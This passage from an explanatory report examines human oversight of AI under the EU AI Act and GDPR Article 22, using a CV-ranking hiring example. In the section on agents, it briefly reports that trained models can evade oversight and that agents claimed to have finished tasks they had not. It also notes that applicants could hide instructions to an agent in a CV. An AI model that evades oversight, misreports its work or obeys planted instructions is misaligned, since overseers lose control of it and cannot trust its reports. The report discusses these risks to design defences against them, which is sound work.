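The last item could matter most for vendors, because a strict limit would stop them from selling a risky system with instructions for the customer to supervise it carefully.

Following the standard will be voluntary. Systems that follow it will be presumed to comply only after the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and only with the requirements it covers. An authority could still challenge such a system but would have to rebut the presumption. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a faster process for delayed AI standards. After a positive enquiry, the standards bodies can skip the formal vote and defer comments to the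 next version. If they do so here, the first edition will arrive sooner but may contain faults that commenters have already reported.

### Agents that act faster than people can review

An AI agent plans a series of actions and carries them out with tools such as email and calendars. A recruitment agent might read CVs, rank the applicants, book interviews and send the rejections. If it handled 6,000 applications a month and took five steps for each, it would take 30,000 steps. A recruiter who spent 30 seconds approving each step would need 250 hours a month, much of it for harmless steps such as opening a file.

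*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a human reviewer satisfies the letter of Article 14 but defeats its purpose. Even the first half of that seems too generous, since the letter of Article 14 includes the word "effectively". The provider has to choose which steps need a person. Nannini and colleagues recommend confirmation before high-impact actions, an undo function where possible, and limits on automation that the deployer can adjust. For the recruitment agent, the controls might look like this:

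| Action | Can the employer undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Extract information from a CV | Yes | Log it and keep the original CV beside it |
| Rank applicants | Yes, until someone acts on the ranking | Let recruiters change it and check for patterns |
| Offer an interview slot | Partly | Allow only approved times and require a recruiter to handle refusals |
| Send a rejection | Not reliably, because the applicant may take another job | Wait for a recruiter's decision on the file |

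Nannini and colleagues suggest that an agent waiting for approval hold only the steps that depend on the decision. For example, it can keep booking interviews for other applicants while one rejection awaits approval. Before it resumes the held steps, it should check whether circumstances have changed.

An instruction in the agent's prompt is a weak way to enforce these limits. Nannini and colleagues warn that training can teach a model to evade oversight even when its instructions forbid it, and cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. The email system itself should therefore block any rejection that a recruiter has not approved, and the log should record what the email system sent as well as what the agent reported.

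Recruitment agents also have a security problem, because an applicant could hide instructions to the agent in a CV. Nannini and colleagues describe a rule of thumb, adopted by Spain's data protection authority, that an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. A recruitment agent easily combines all three.

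A person who approves only an agent's important steps can still miss harm that builds up across many small ones. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. The agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week it turns away mostly students, because their requests tend to come at short notice. A recruitment agent could similarly turn away mostly applicants who work shifts and cannot take the first interview slot.

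Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge set out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should respect and when it must hand a decision back. After each period of work, she inspects the results and revises these terms. This approach suits the interview problem, because an employer can decide in advance that a refused slot never counts against an applicant and then check who dropped out. Rejections still need approval, because inspection comes too late for someone the agent has already turned away.

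Stopping an agent is difficult too. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an automatic shutdown works only if someone has foreseen the events that should trigger it, and that some actions cannot be undone. This is a good reason to restrict irreversible actions from the start. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's November 2026 statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers also call for stronger testing and human oversight where AI is highly autonomous or its effects are difficult to reverse.

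### A review screen for the hiring example

Suppose the ranking software recommends rejecting an applicant for a warehouse job because it found no forklift licence. The licence is in the CV, in a narrow side column that the software failed to read. The vendor could design the recruiter's screen to work as follows:

1. The recruiter sees the CV beside the job requirements, without the recommendation, and records a provisional choice: interview, reject or unsure. This takes longer than starting from the software's answer, but she has to read the file before she can agree with it.
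2. The screen then shows the recommendation and the reason, "forklift licence: not found", with the passages the software used. It warns that the software often misreads CVs with columns. If the software could not read enough of the file, it gives no recommendation.
3. She corrects the missing licence and chooses "interview". Agreeing and disagreeing take the same number of clicks, and the software never requires a written reason only for disagreement. There is no button for rejecting a whole page of applicants.
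4. The software updates the applicant's status at once and cancels any draft rejection. Other rejection letters wait until the end of the next working day, so a recruiter who has second thoughts can reopen a file.
5. The log keeps her provisional choice, the recommendation, the correction, the final decision, the times and the version of the software.

A "stop recommendations" button stays visible throughout. When a recruiter presses it, the software stops ranking and holds all unsent rejections. Applications still arrive in a plain list sorted by date, so recruiters can keep hiring without the software. A supervisor can see which files the software processed before the stop and must give a reason before restarting it.

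The supervisor also has a page showing results across all vacancies. The software normally recommends rejecting 75% of applicants. If the rate rises to 90% for one job, or if recruiters keep correcting the same kind of error, the page shows an alert and the supervisor can send the examples to the vendor.

Before selling the software, the vendor should test the screen with recruiters, using files with planted errors. The instructions for use should state how long the recruiters spent on each file. Reviewing the 4,500 recommended rejections each month takes 25 hours at 20 seconds a file and 300 hours at four minutes a file. If the recruiters in the test took four minutes, an employer that sets aside 25 hours has no reason to expect the same results.

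## Choosing, training and equipping the overseers

Article 26 lists the duties of deployers, such as the employer that buys the ranking software. The Digital Omnibus did not change the wording of these duties. The consolidated text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, gives little detail on how to carry them out.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, has been more practical. Its 2025 report, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, explains why oversight fails and how organisations can improve it. In May 2026 the EDPS turned the report into a self-assessment form, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The checklist is meant for EU institutions, and the EDPS warns that it is not a formal test of legal compliance. An employer could meet every item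 and still breach Article 26, but it can adopt many of the checklist's arrangements.

### Following the instructions for use

The deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system in line with the provider's instructions. For example, the provider of CV-ranking software might warn that it misreads CVs with columns and tell employers to have a recruiter judge those CVs without the software. Giving staff the instructions would not be enough, because the employer would also need a way to find those CVs and send them to a recruiter.

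Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it implements the oversight measures "indicated by the provider". This wording supports the Spanish agency AESIA's view that the deployer must carry out those measures. If the provider calls for a weekly check of a sample of rejections, an employer using the system can choose who does it and on which day, but probably can't skip it.

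The deployer must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Applicants write their own CVs, but the employer writes the job requirements that the software compares the CVs with. If a manager asks for a degree that a warehouse job doesn't need, the software may reject hundreds of suitable people while working as designed. A recruiter who checks each file against the same requirements won't notice anything wrong.

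Before using a high-risk system, a public authority must also check whether it is in the EU database. If the system should be there and isn't, the authority may not use it and must tell the provider or distributor.

### Competence, training, authority and support

The Act does not define the competence, training, authority and support that overseers need under Article 26(2), so the employer has to work out what each means for its own system.

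A competent overseer could judge the case without the system. The EDPS's examples are knowledge of radiology for software that reads scans and of finance for software that scores borrowers. For a warehouse job, the overseer should know which forklift licences are valid and how foreign certificates compare. A data scientist who understands the ranking model but has never hired a warehouse worker would miss many of the 225 wrong rejections.

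In the checklist, the EDPS recommends keeping a competency matrix, a table of the skills each role needs, and regularly testing how people decide without the system. Practice without the system also maintains a skill that recruiters could otherwise lose. If recruiters have to enter their own choice before the system shows a recommendation, they get this practice on every file. If the system shows the recommendation at once, the employer could set aside 30 files a month for each recruiter to judge without it.

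Training should cover the specific system and its failures. The EDPS would include how the system works, examples of its wrong outputs, and what the overseer is expected to do, with which tools and for what purpose. It cites research in which people who had experienced a system's failures during training were less prone to automation bias. For the ranking software, the trainer could use real CVs that the software misread. Recruiters also need to know which errors matter most. An applicant who is wrongly rejected loses the chance of a job, while wrongly keeping someone in takes up some of the employer's time in reading or an interview. Where there is no single right answer, as with an applicant who is changing careers, recruiters need criteria for a good decision. The employer should review the training whenever the vendor updates the software, because an update can fix old errors and introduce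 new ones.

Authority means that the overseer can change or stop something and that her managers accept it when she does. The EDPS describes how Polish job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were formally allowed to override the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also had too much work and no clear guidance on when to override.

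To avoid this, the EDPS recommends writing the power to override into the task description and giving overseers "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system, without risk of reprisal, if they suspect a general fault. An employer may hesitate to let one recruiter shut down hiring software for the entire company. It could let her halt the software until the end of the next working day, when a supervisor would have to decide whether to restart it, so a false alarm would delay hiring by about a day. Reprisals can also be indirect. If the employer rates recruiters by files per hour, anyone who stops to correct an error gets a lower rating.

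The EDPS recommends a formal procedure for conflicts between two overseers, or between an overseer and a system that reports high confidence, with a documented tie-breaker and senior managers as the last resort. However, such a procedure discourages overrides if recruiters must escalate every disagreement with a confident recommendation but can agree with one click. For the ranking software, a simple tie-breaker would be to keep the applicant under consideration whenever two recruiters disagree.

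Support includes working tools, someone to ask and, above all, enough time. The checklist includes a maximum workload for each shift, a ban on other work during reviews, and rotation between tasks so that overseers don't fall into a routine. It also includes compulsory breaks after high-stakes or distressing decisions. These breaks matter more in child protection than in warehouse recruitment. A recruiter who keeps moving between unfamiliar occupations becomes less competent in each, so she could instead alternate between reviewing files and interviewing for the same kinds of job.

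An overseer can have all four qualities and still fail if the organisation rewards something else. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported and generated debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many sent them out without a proper review because their targets favoured volume over accuracy. The EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

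The evidence for all this should show what happened in practice. Sharma, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, draws on about a dozen assessments of deployers and reports that many point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Sharma, who founded a consultancy in this field, would look for a named reviewer, her decision-making power, the events that should make her intervene, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. For the four qualities, the employer could collect the following:

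| Quality | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | A job title | Results on files that the recruiter judged without the software |
| Training | A certificate of attendance | Her answers to practice cases based on the software's known failures |
| Authority | A sentence in the job description | Logged overrides and halts that took effect, and no penalties for them |
| Support | A staffing plan | Actual review hours, files per shift and what managers did about backlogs |

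Even the better evidence doesn't show how many of the 225 errors the recruiters catch. The employer needs tests with planted errors or audits of past decisions to estimate that number.

### AI literacy after the Omnibus

Article 4 contains a broader training duty, which has applied since February 2025 to providers and deployers of all AI systems, including ordinary chatbots. The original version required them to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks.

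The Omnibus weakened the AI literacy duty. Under the current wording, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, organisations must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The measures must take account of people's existing knowledge, the context in which they use the system and the people affected by it. The European Union justifies the change in the recitals by saying that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

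In *AI literacy*, Germany's federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the new duty does not require standardised courses, external certificates or an AI officer. The duty extends to contractors, so an employer that hires temporary recruiters through an agency has to include them. The regulator recommends recording what the training covered, how long it lasted and who took part, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. It suggests teaching the basics of AI first, then the organisation's own systems and their risks, and finally what specific roles require.

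Overseers of high-risk systems need role-specific training. Article 4 now requires employers only to make an effort on AI literacy, but Article 26(2) still requires overseers to have the necessary competence and training. A company that cuts its recruiters' training because Article 4 has been relaxed could therefore breach Article 26 from December 2027.

### Informing workers and applicants

An employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it starts using a high-risk system at the workplace. The duty covers workers who "will be subject to" the system, which clearly includes employees who apply for another job in the company. It is less clear whether the duty covers the recruiters, because the ranking software does not rank them. But the software records their decisions and how long they took, so a careful employer would inform them too. The AI Act leaves in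 place any stronger rights that workers have under national law or a collective agreement, such as a right to be consulted.

Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist in decisions about people must also tell those people that they are subject to the system. For the ranking software, that means telling all 6,000 applicants a month, including the 1,500 it recommends keeping in. The Act does not set a time for this notice. It is better to put it in the application form than in the rejection letter, because applicants who know about the software in advance can submit a CV without columns.

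### Monitoring, logs and suspension

Once the software is running, the employer has to monitor it according to the vendor's instructions and pass relevant information to the vendor. The employer should therefore make a named supervisor responsible for checking the results across all vacancies. A bank or other financial institution can meet this monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

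The deployer must keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the vendor stores the logs, the employer should secure access to them in the contract, or it may be unable to show what its recruiters did. Six months may be too short if rejected applicants can still bring claims after that, although data protection law limits how long the employer may keep personal data. Sharma finds that most mid-sized companies have a retention policy but often cannot prove that it covers a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

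Article 26(5) distinguishes between a risk and a serious incident:

- If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.
- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

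Article 3's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, even if nobody is physically injured. If the software misses one applicant's forklift licence, the recruiter corrects the file and the employer tells the vendor about the error. But if the employer discovers that the software has been rejecting women because of gaps for maternity leave, this may be unlawful discrimination and therefore a serious incident.

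For cases between these two, the employer needs to set a threshold in advance. For example, it could suspend the software if recruiters correct the same kind of error ten times in a week, or if one group's rejection rate rises sharply without explanation. The Act sets no such thresholds, and without one the decision to suspend falls to whoever is on duty, probably while managers are waiting to fill vacancies. The EDPS also recommends a root-cause analysis after a failure, so that the organisation does not simply blame the recruiter who missed it.

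### Oversight in the fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also describe their oversight in writing before they first use the system, as part of the fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27. This applies to public bodies and private organisations providing public services if they use an Annex III system outside critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to score people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The private employer in the hiring example is exempt, but a town council using the same ranking software would have to complete the assessment.

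The assessment covers how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected and what harm they could suffer. It must also describe how the deployer will implement human oversight according to the instructions for use, and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a template that the EU's AI Office must develop, and updates the assessment when something changes.

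A useful description from the council would name the roles involved, the files each person reviews, the time available, who can stop the software and what happens to applications while it is stopped. "A recruiter reviews all recommendations" would be a poor description because it leaves out most of these details. If the council later halves the number of reviewers, it has to update the description. Article 27 requires the council only to describe its oversight, which can still fail even if the description is well written.

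Many deployers also need a data protection impact assessment, for which they must use the information the provider supplies. The Omnibus made it easier to combine this with the fundamental rights assessment. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the old text required the fundamental rights assessment to "complement" the data protection one. Now the deployer can refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them in. A private employer could voluntarily add a description of its oversight to its data protection assessment.

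### Staffing the review

The ranking software recommends 4,500 rejections a month. Reviewing them at four minutes each takes 300 hours, so the employer needs three people with 100 review hours each. Over 20 working days, each person reads 75 files a day, which takes five hours and leaves time for breaks, training and other work. Seventy-five would also be a sensible daily limit. If one of the three goes on holiday for two weeks, 750 files will pile up unless the employer has trained a replacement.

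At 30 seconds each, the same files take 37.5 hours, so one person could review them all with time to spare. The Act does not rule out either figure, but 30 seconds is barely enough time to open a CV and find the relevant line.

The longer review is hard to defend to a finance director because it saves no reading time. Without the software, recruiters would spend 400 hours reading all 6,000 applications for four minutes each. With it, they spend 300 hours on the recommended rejections and 100 hours on the other 1,500 applications, which they have to read anyway. The employer may still gain a second opinion on every file, but if it bought the software to save reading time, there is pressure on recruiters to read faster or on the employer to have them read fewer files.

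Recruiters can read fewer files by sampling or by reviewing according to risk. In the comparison below, sampling means that they read a random 10% of recommended rejections. For review by risk, suppose that 900 files have a warning sign, such as an unusual layout or a score just below the cut-off, and that these files contain 135 of the 225 errors. The recruiters read all 900 and a random 10% of the other 3,600.

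| Approach | Files read | Hours at four minutes each | Wrong rejections among the files read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 4,500 | 300 | 225 |
| Sampling | 450 | 30 | About 22 |
| Review by risk, plus a sample | 1,260 | 84 | About 144 |

The last column is an upper limit, because recruiters will miss some of the errors in front of them.

Only full review gives every applicant a chance of correction before the rejection goes out. But the software is right in 19 of every 20 files, so even a recruiter who misses nothing reads for 80 minutes to find one error. The EDPS warns that people become less vigilant when failures are rare.

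Sampling takes little work and is good at revealing patterns, especially if the sample includes some applicants the software recommends keeping. The EDPS accepts it where there are too many decisions to review individually, but points out that it usually happens after the decisions have taken effect and doesn't help people outside the sample. In the example, about 200 people would be wrongly rejected without a recruiter reviewing the decision. Holding the letters until recruiters have read the sample would help only if the employer is prepared to stop the whole batch when it finds a problem.

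With review by risk, recruiters spend more time on the files where errors are most likely. The EDPS recommends closer scrutiny of high-risk and low-confidence cases. This works only if the warning signs are good. Software that misses a forklift licence may give a high confidence score to its finding that the applicant has none, so the score won't flag the file. The random sample of unflagged files is meant to reveal such errors, and when it does, the employer should change the warning signs.

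Full review is the safest starting point for rejections. The employer could move to review by risk once it knows from its own records where the errors are, unless the vendor's instructions or data protection law requires a person to look at every file. Sampling alone suits outputs that are easy to correct later, such as the order in which recruiters call the remaining applicants.

The choice also matters if the employer has to suspend the software. Reading every application by hand takes 400 hours a month. An employer that has kept only 84 hours of trained reviewers' time a month will have to find the rest at short notice or slow down its hiring, and it may be tempted to leave faulty software running instead. Before any suspension, it should decide which vacancies can wait and train other employees who could help.

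## When a person must take part in each decision

Article 14 of the AI Act does not generally require a person to make each decision. An employer that reads only a sample of the 4,500 rejections its software recommends each month may therefore still comply. The Act's rules on biometric identification, the EU's data protection law and its directive on platform work require more human involvement.

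Data protection law matters most in the hiring example. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and has no exception for older software, so it already binds an employer whose duties under the AI Act do not start until December 2027.

### Two people for a biometric match

A football stadium might use remote biometric identification to compare faces at the gates with photographs of banned supporters, if data protection law allows it. Under Article 14(5), as the European Commission reproduces it, the stadium may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover a door system that only checks whether someone is the employee named on a pass.

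The two checks can be simple. According to recital 73 of the Act, the people making them may work for different organisations, one of them may be the person operating the system, and automatic log entries can be enough to record the checks.

The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force can't use this exception without such a law. But the exception covers fields in which a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. Its best justification is urgency, for instance when an officer searching live video for a kidnapped child has no colleague nearby. That justifies exempting urgent cases, and a national parliament could limit its exception to them, but the Act does not require it to. The rest of Article 14 still applies where the exception is used.

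The second checker helps less when the two people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches and each checker wrongly confirms 20% of them. With one checker, 20 false matches pass. If the checkers' errors are independent, the second wrongly confirms 20% of those 20, so 4 pass.

The two checkers' errors are unlikely to be independent, though. The system picks the person in the database who looks most like the one on camera, so both checkers are judging the same lookalike, often in the same blurred image. If the second checker wrongly confirms half of the 20 matches that fooled the first, 10 pass. If the two always make the same mistakes, all 20 pass.

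Checking "separately" helps because a checker who cannot see her colleague's answer cannot copy it. The same bad image may still mislead her, so the stadium could show her a different frame of the video. A second check also means that more genuine matches are rejected. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of genuine matches and their errors are independent, the stadium misses 19% of the banned supporters its system finds, up from 10% with one checker.

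### Police searches of recorded footage

Police often identify people later, from recordings. When they use a high-risk system to search for a particular suspect or convicted person this way, Article 26(10), in the European Commission's text, requires authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. Police must request it beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence, such as footage of the crime. If the court or authority refuses, police must stop using the system for that search and delete the personal data linked to it. The article also bans untargeted use with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person.

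The judge who authorises the search does not check the resulting match. Article 26(10) separately forbids the police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, but the Act does not specify what else they need. An officer who looks at the same two pictures and agrees with the system adds little, while a witness or a phone record adds evidence that doesn't depend on the face. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives a reason to look for such evidence when it cites British research in which London police officers overestimated how reliable live facial recognition was.

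### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Rejecting a job applicant will normally have a significant enough effect, since Recital 71 gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that the article is worded as an individual right but works as a general prohibition. An employer must therefore involve a person before the decision is made, even if no applicant asks for this.

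The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Levitina argues that a human must deal with the objection, since having another automated process judge the first one would make no sense.

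Article 22 applies whether or not the software is AI. The online form that rejects everyone without a work permit probably falls outside the AI Act, but it still makes automated decisions about people, so the employer needs one of the three exceptions to use it without a human reviewer.

### A score can be the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 broadly in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. After a bank refused someone a loan because of a poor score, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the customer would have had little protection, because the agency would have denied making a decision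 and the bank could not have explained the score.

An employer therefore can't assume that a ranking only prepares the decision because a recruiter sends the rejection. The Court did not say how heavily a person must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision, but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. On a broad reading, software could be making the decisions wherever recruiters nearly always follow its rankings. A narrower reading would cover only cases in which recruiters add no real assessment of their own.

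The narrower reading suits the hiring example better. Even a perfect recruiter would agree with 95% of the software's recommended rejections, because only 5% are wrong. A high rate of agreement therefore can't show by itself that the software made the decisions. How the recruiter reached her answer matters more.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

In joint guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, European data protection authorities warn that a company cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture.

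This test is stricter than requiring a human in the loop. A recruiter who approves every rejection without reading it is still in the loop, in Baum and Laux's terms, but under the guidelines the rejections still count as solely automated.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens turned the test into questions for organisations, in a draft that it published for consultation in March 2025. *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), its press release on the final version that July, mentions the review of online job applications as one use. The guidance is not a checklist and does not bind the courts, but its examples show how a review can fail:

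- **The reviewer lacks information.** An algorithm marks a warehouse worker as underperforming because he clocked in late, and a reviewer who can see his calendar finds a dentist's appointment. If she has no room to consider anything the algorithm left out, the decision may still count as solely automated.
- **She comes in too late.** Her review means less if she only checks a finished result, particularly one whose origin she can't see. A thorough analysis before the final decision can still be meaningful.
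- **She can't change anything.** A manager notices that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has ever told him how to correct the system.
- **The score outweighs her judgement.** After an interview she doubts that a candidate can lead a team, but the software has given the candidate 9 for leadership on the basis of a cover letter. Her impression is harder to justify than a number, so she may drop it.

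The authority sets no minimum time for a review, because the time needed depends on the decision. It also accepts that some criteria, such as a required number of years' experience, suit an algorithm, and that human reviewers have their own biases. Like the EDPS, it suggests having reviewers decide some cases without the algorithm's answer.

An organisation must also be able to prove that its reviews were meaningful. The Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, used automated tools to select people for checks. The data protection authority was concerned, among other things, that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax administration could not yet show that it did.

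In advice from October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies may select cases by algorithm without a specific law if they first examine and address the risk of discrimination and a person then meaningfully assesses each selected case. That reasoning doesn't transfer easily to hiring. The tax office leaves alone the people its software doesn't select, but a job applicant whose file isn't selected for review loses the chance of a job.

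### Can the employer read only some of the files?

Reviewing only some of the recommended rejections now looks legally risky. If recruiters read a random 10% of them, 4,050 applicants a month are turned away without anyone looking at their files. If recruiters read the files with warning signs plus a sample of the rest, the number is 3,240. Unless a person assesses those applicants in some other meaningful way, the employer needs an exception under Article 22 for each of them.

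Consent is a weak basis, because it must be freely given and someone who needs a job can't easily refuse. The contract exception is more promising. The joint guidelines accept that a company with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. But the employer in the example receives 6,000 applications a month and could read them all in 400 hours, so it would have trouble arguing that automation is necessary rather than just cheaper. Until it has a better argument, it should have a recruiter read each applicant's file before rejecting them.

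### The proposed change to Article 22

The contract exception may widen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in an omnibus separate from the one that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, the EU's data protection bodies also wanted to keep the prohibition in principle.

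The member states moved closer to the critics on how the article is structured but kept much of the change's effect. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026), an explanatory note from April 2026, presents a compromise that preserves the prohibition and its exceptions. However, a new recital would make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The May draft (Council of the EU, 2026) adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

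The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* says negotiations can start only after that. For now, Article 22 applies unchanged.

If the May wording became law, it would weaken the objection that the employer could read the files instead. The employer would still have to show that automating the rejections was necessary for hiring, and offer a human review to anyone who asked. The AI Act would still require the employer to oversee the software from December 2027, so it could not just automate rejections and dismiss its recruiters.

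### What a rejected applicant can claim

The warehouse applicant whose forklift licence the software missed can ask the employer for meaningful information about the logic involved if her rejection was solely automated. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

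An explanation of how different data would have changed the result may meet that standard, but a complicated formula or a description of every step does not. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

A good explanation for the warehouse applicant would be that the software found no forklift licence and would have recommended an interview if it had found one. She could reply the same day that the licence is on the first page. If the employer relied on the contract exception, she could also demand that a person reconsider her application. The GDPR normally gives the employer a month to respond, and someone else may have the job by then.

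These rights are hard to use if the employer maintains that a recruiter made the decision. Levitina points out that a company may then conclude it need not tell people about automated decision-making at all, so they do not know there is anything to contest.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap, because it also covers decisions that a person takes on the basis of a system's output. It applies to the uses in Annex III other than critical infrastructure, when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but is not entitled to a new decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it will matter most when a recruiter was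 genuinely involved. Since it depends on the high-risk classification, the applicant probably cannot rely on it before December 2027.

People who work through digital platforms, such as delivery couriers, have stronger rights under the Platform Work Directive. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and the platform cannot rely on the GDPR's contract exception to avoid this. The worker can ask for an explanation of any decision an automated system made or supported, and can request a human review of it. The platform must reply to the review request within two weeks. The directive also protects the people who oversee the system from dismissal for overriding it. It does not cover the warehouse applicant, because she is not working through a platform.

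### When the reviewer only clicks

Now suppose the employer's recruiter opens a page of 50 recommended rejections and presses "confirm all" without opening a CV. The warehouse applicant is one of the 50. For the last row, suppose instead that she is a courier and the click closes her account.

| Rule | What she should get | What the click gives her |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Oversight by someone able to notice and correct errors | Nothing, since the recruiter has not seen the licence |
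| GDPR, Article 22, before the decision | A meaningful assessment by a person | A token gesture, so the rejection is still solely automated |
| GDPR, Article 22, on request | A person who considers her objection | At most a second click on the same recommendation |
| *Dun & Bradstreet* and Article 86 | An explanation of how the result came about | A recruiter who doesn't know the reason |
| Platform Work Directive | A human decision and a reasoned reply to her request for review | A person's name on the software's decision |

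The employer might have done better to automate the rejections openly. If it could show that automation was necessary for hiring, it would have a legal basis, and the applicant would know she could ask for a person to look at her file. Because the employer presents the click as a human decision, she has no reason to ask, and no one reads her licence.

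## Why human overseers miss errors

A recruiter who clicks "confirm all" without looking misses every error, but people who check the AI's output also miss errors, even in experiments where they have the file and full authority to disagree.

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, defines two kinds of mistake that automation bias leads to, using examples from older research on automation. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, she overlooks a problem because the system did not point it out. A recruiter who confirms the rejection of the warehouse applicant with the forklift licence makes an error of commission. She makes an error of omission if the software recommends someone with an expired licence without a warning and she doesn't check the date. People can also rely on a system too little. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this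 often happens after false alarms.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias varies in strength and duration with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The percentages below therefore can't predict how many of the employer's 225 wrong rejections its recruiters would miss.

### Screening applicants with biased advice

The experiment closest to the hiring example comes from the University of Washington. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 575 people recruited online in the United States to choose candidates for interview, and analysed usable answers from 528 of them. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, which the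 CVs signalled through names and club memberships. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so the researchers could discard the answers of anyone who picked him.

Each participant worked through four vacancies, the first without AI. For the other three, a simulated AI recommended candidates with no bias, moderate bias or severe bias. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models ranked similar CVs.

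For well-paid jobs, participants chose mostly White candidates 49% of the time when they had no AI advice. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. Hiring experience did not noticeably change the results.

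Since the four main candidates were equally good, no single choice was a mistake, and a participant with nothing at stake might reasonably let the AI break the tie. A recruiter who can find a forklift licence in a candidate's CV has a better reason to disagree with the AI. The experiment is more informative about discrimination that builds up over many decisions. Each choice looked defensible on its own, so someone would have to compare the totals to notice the bias.

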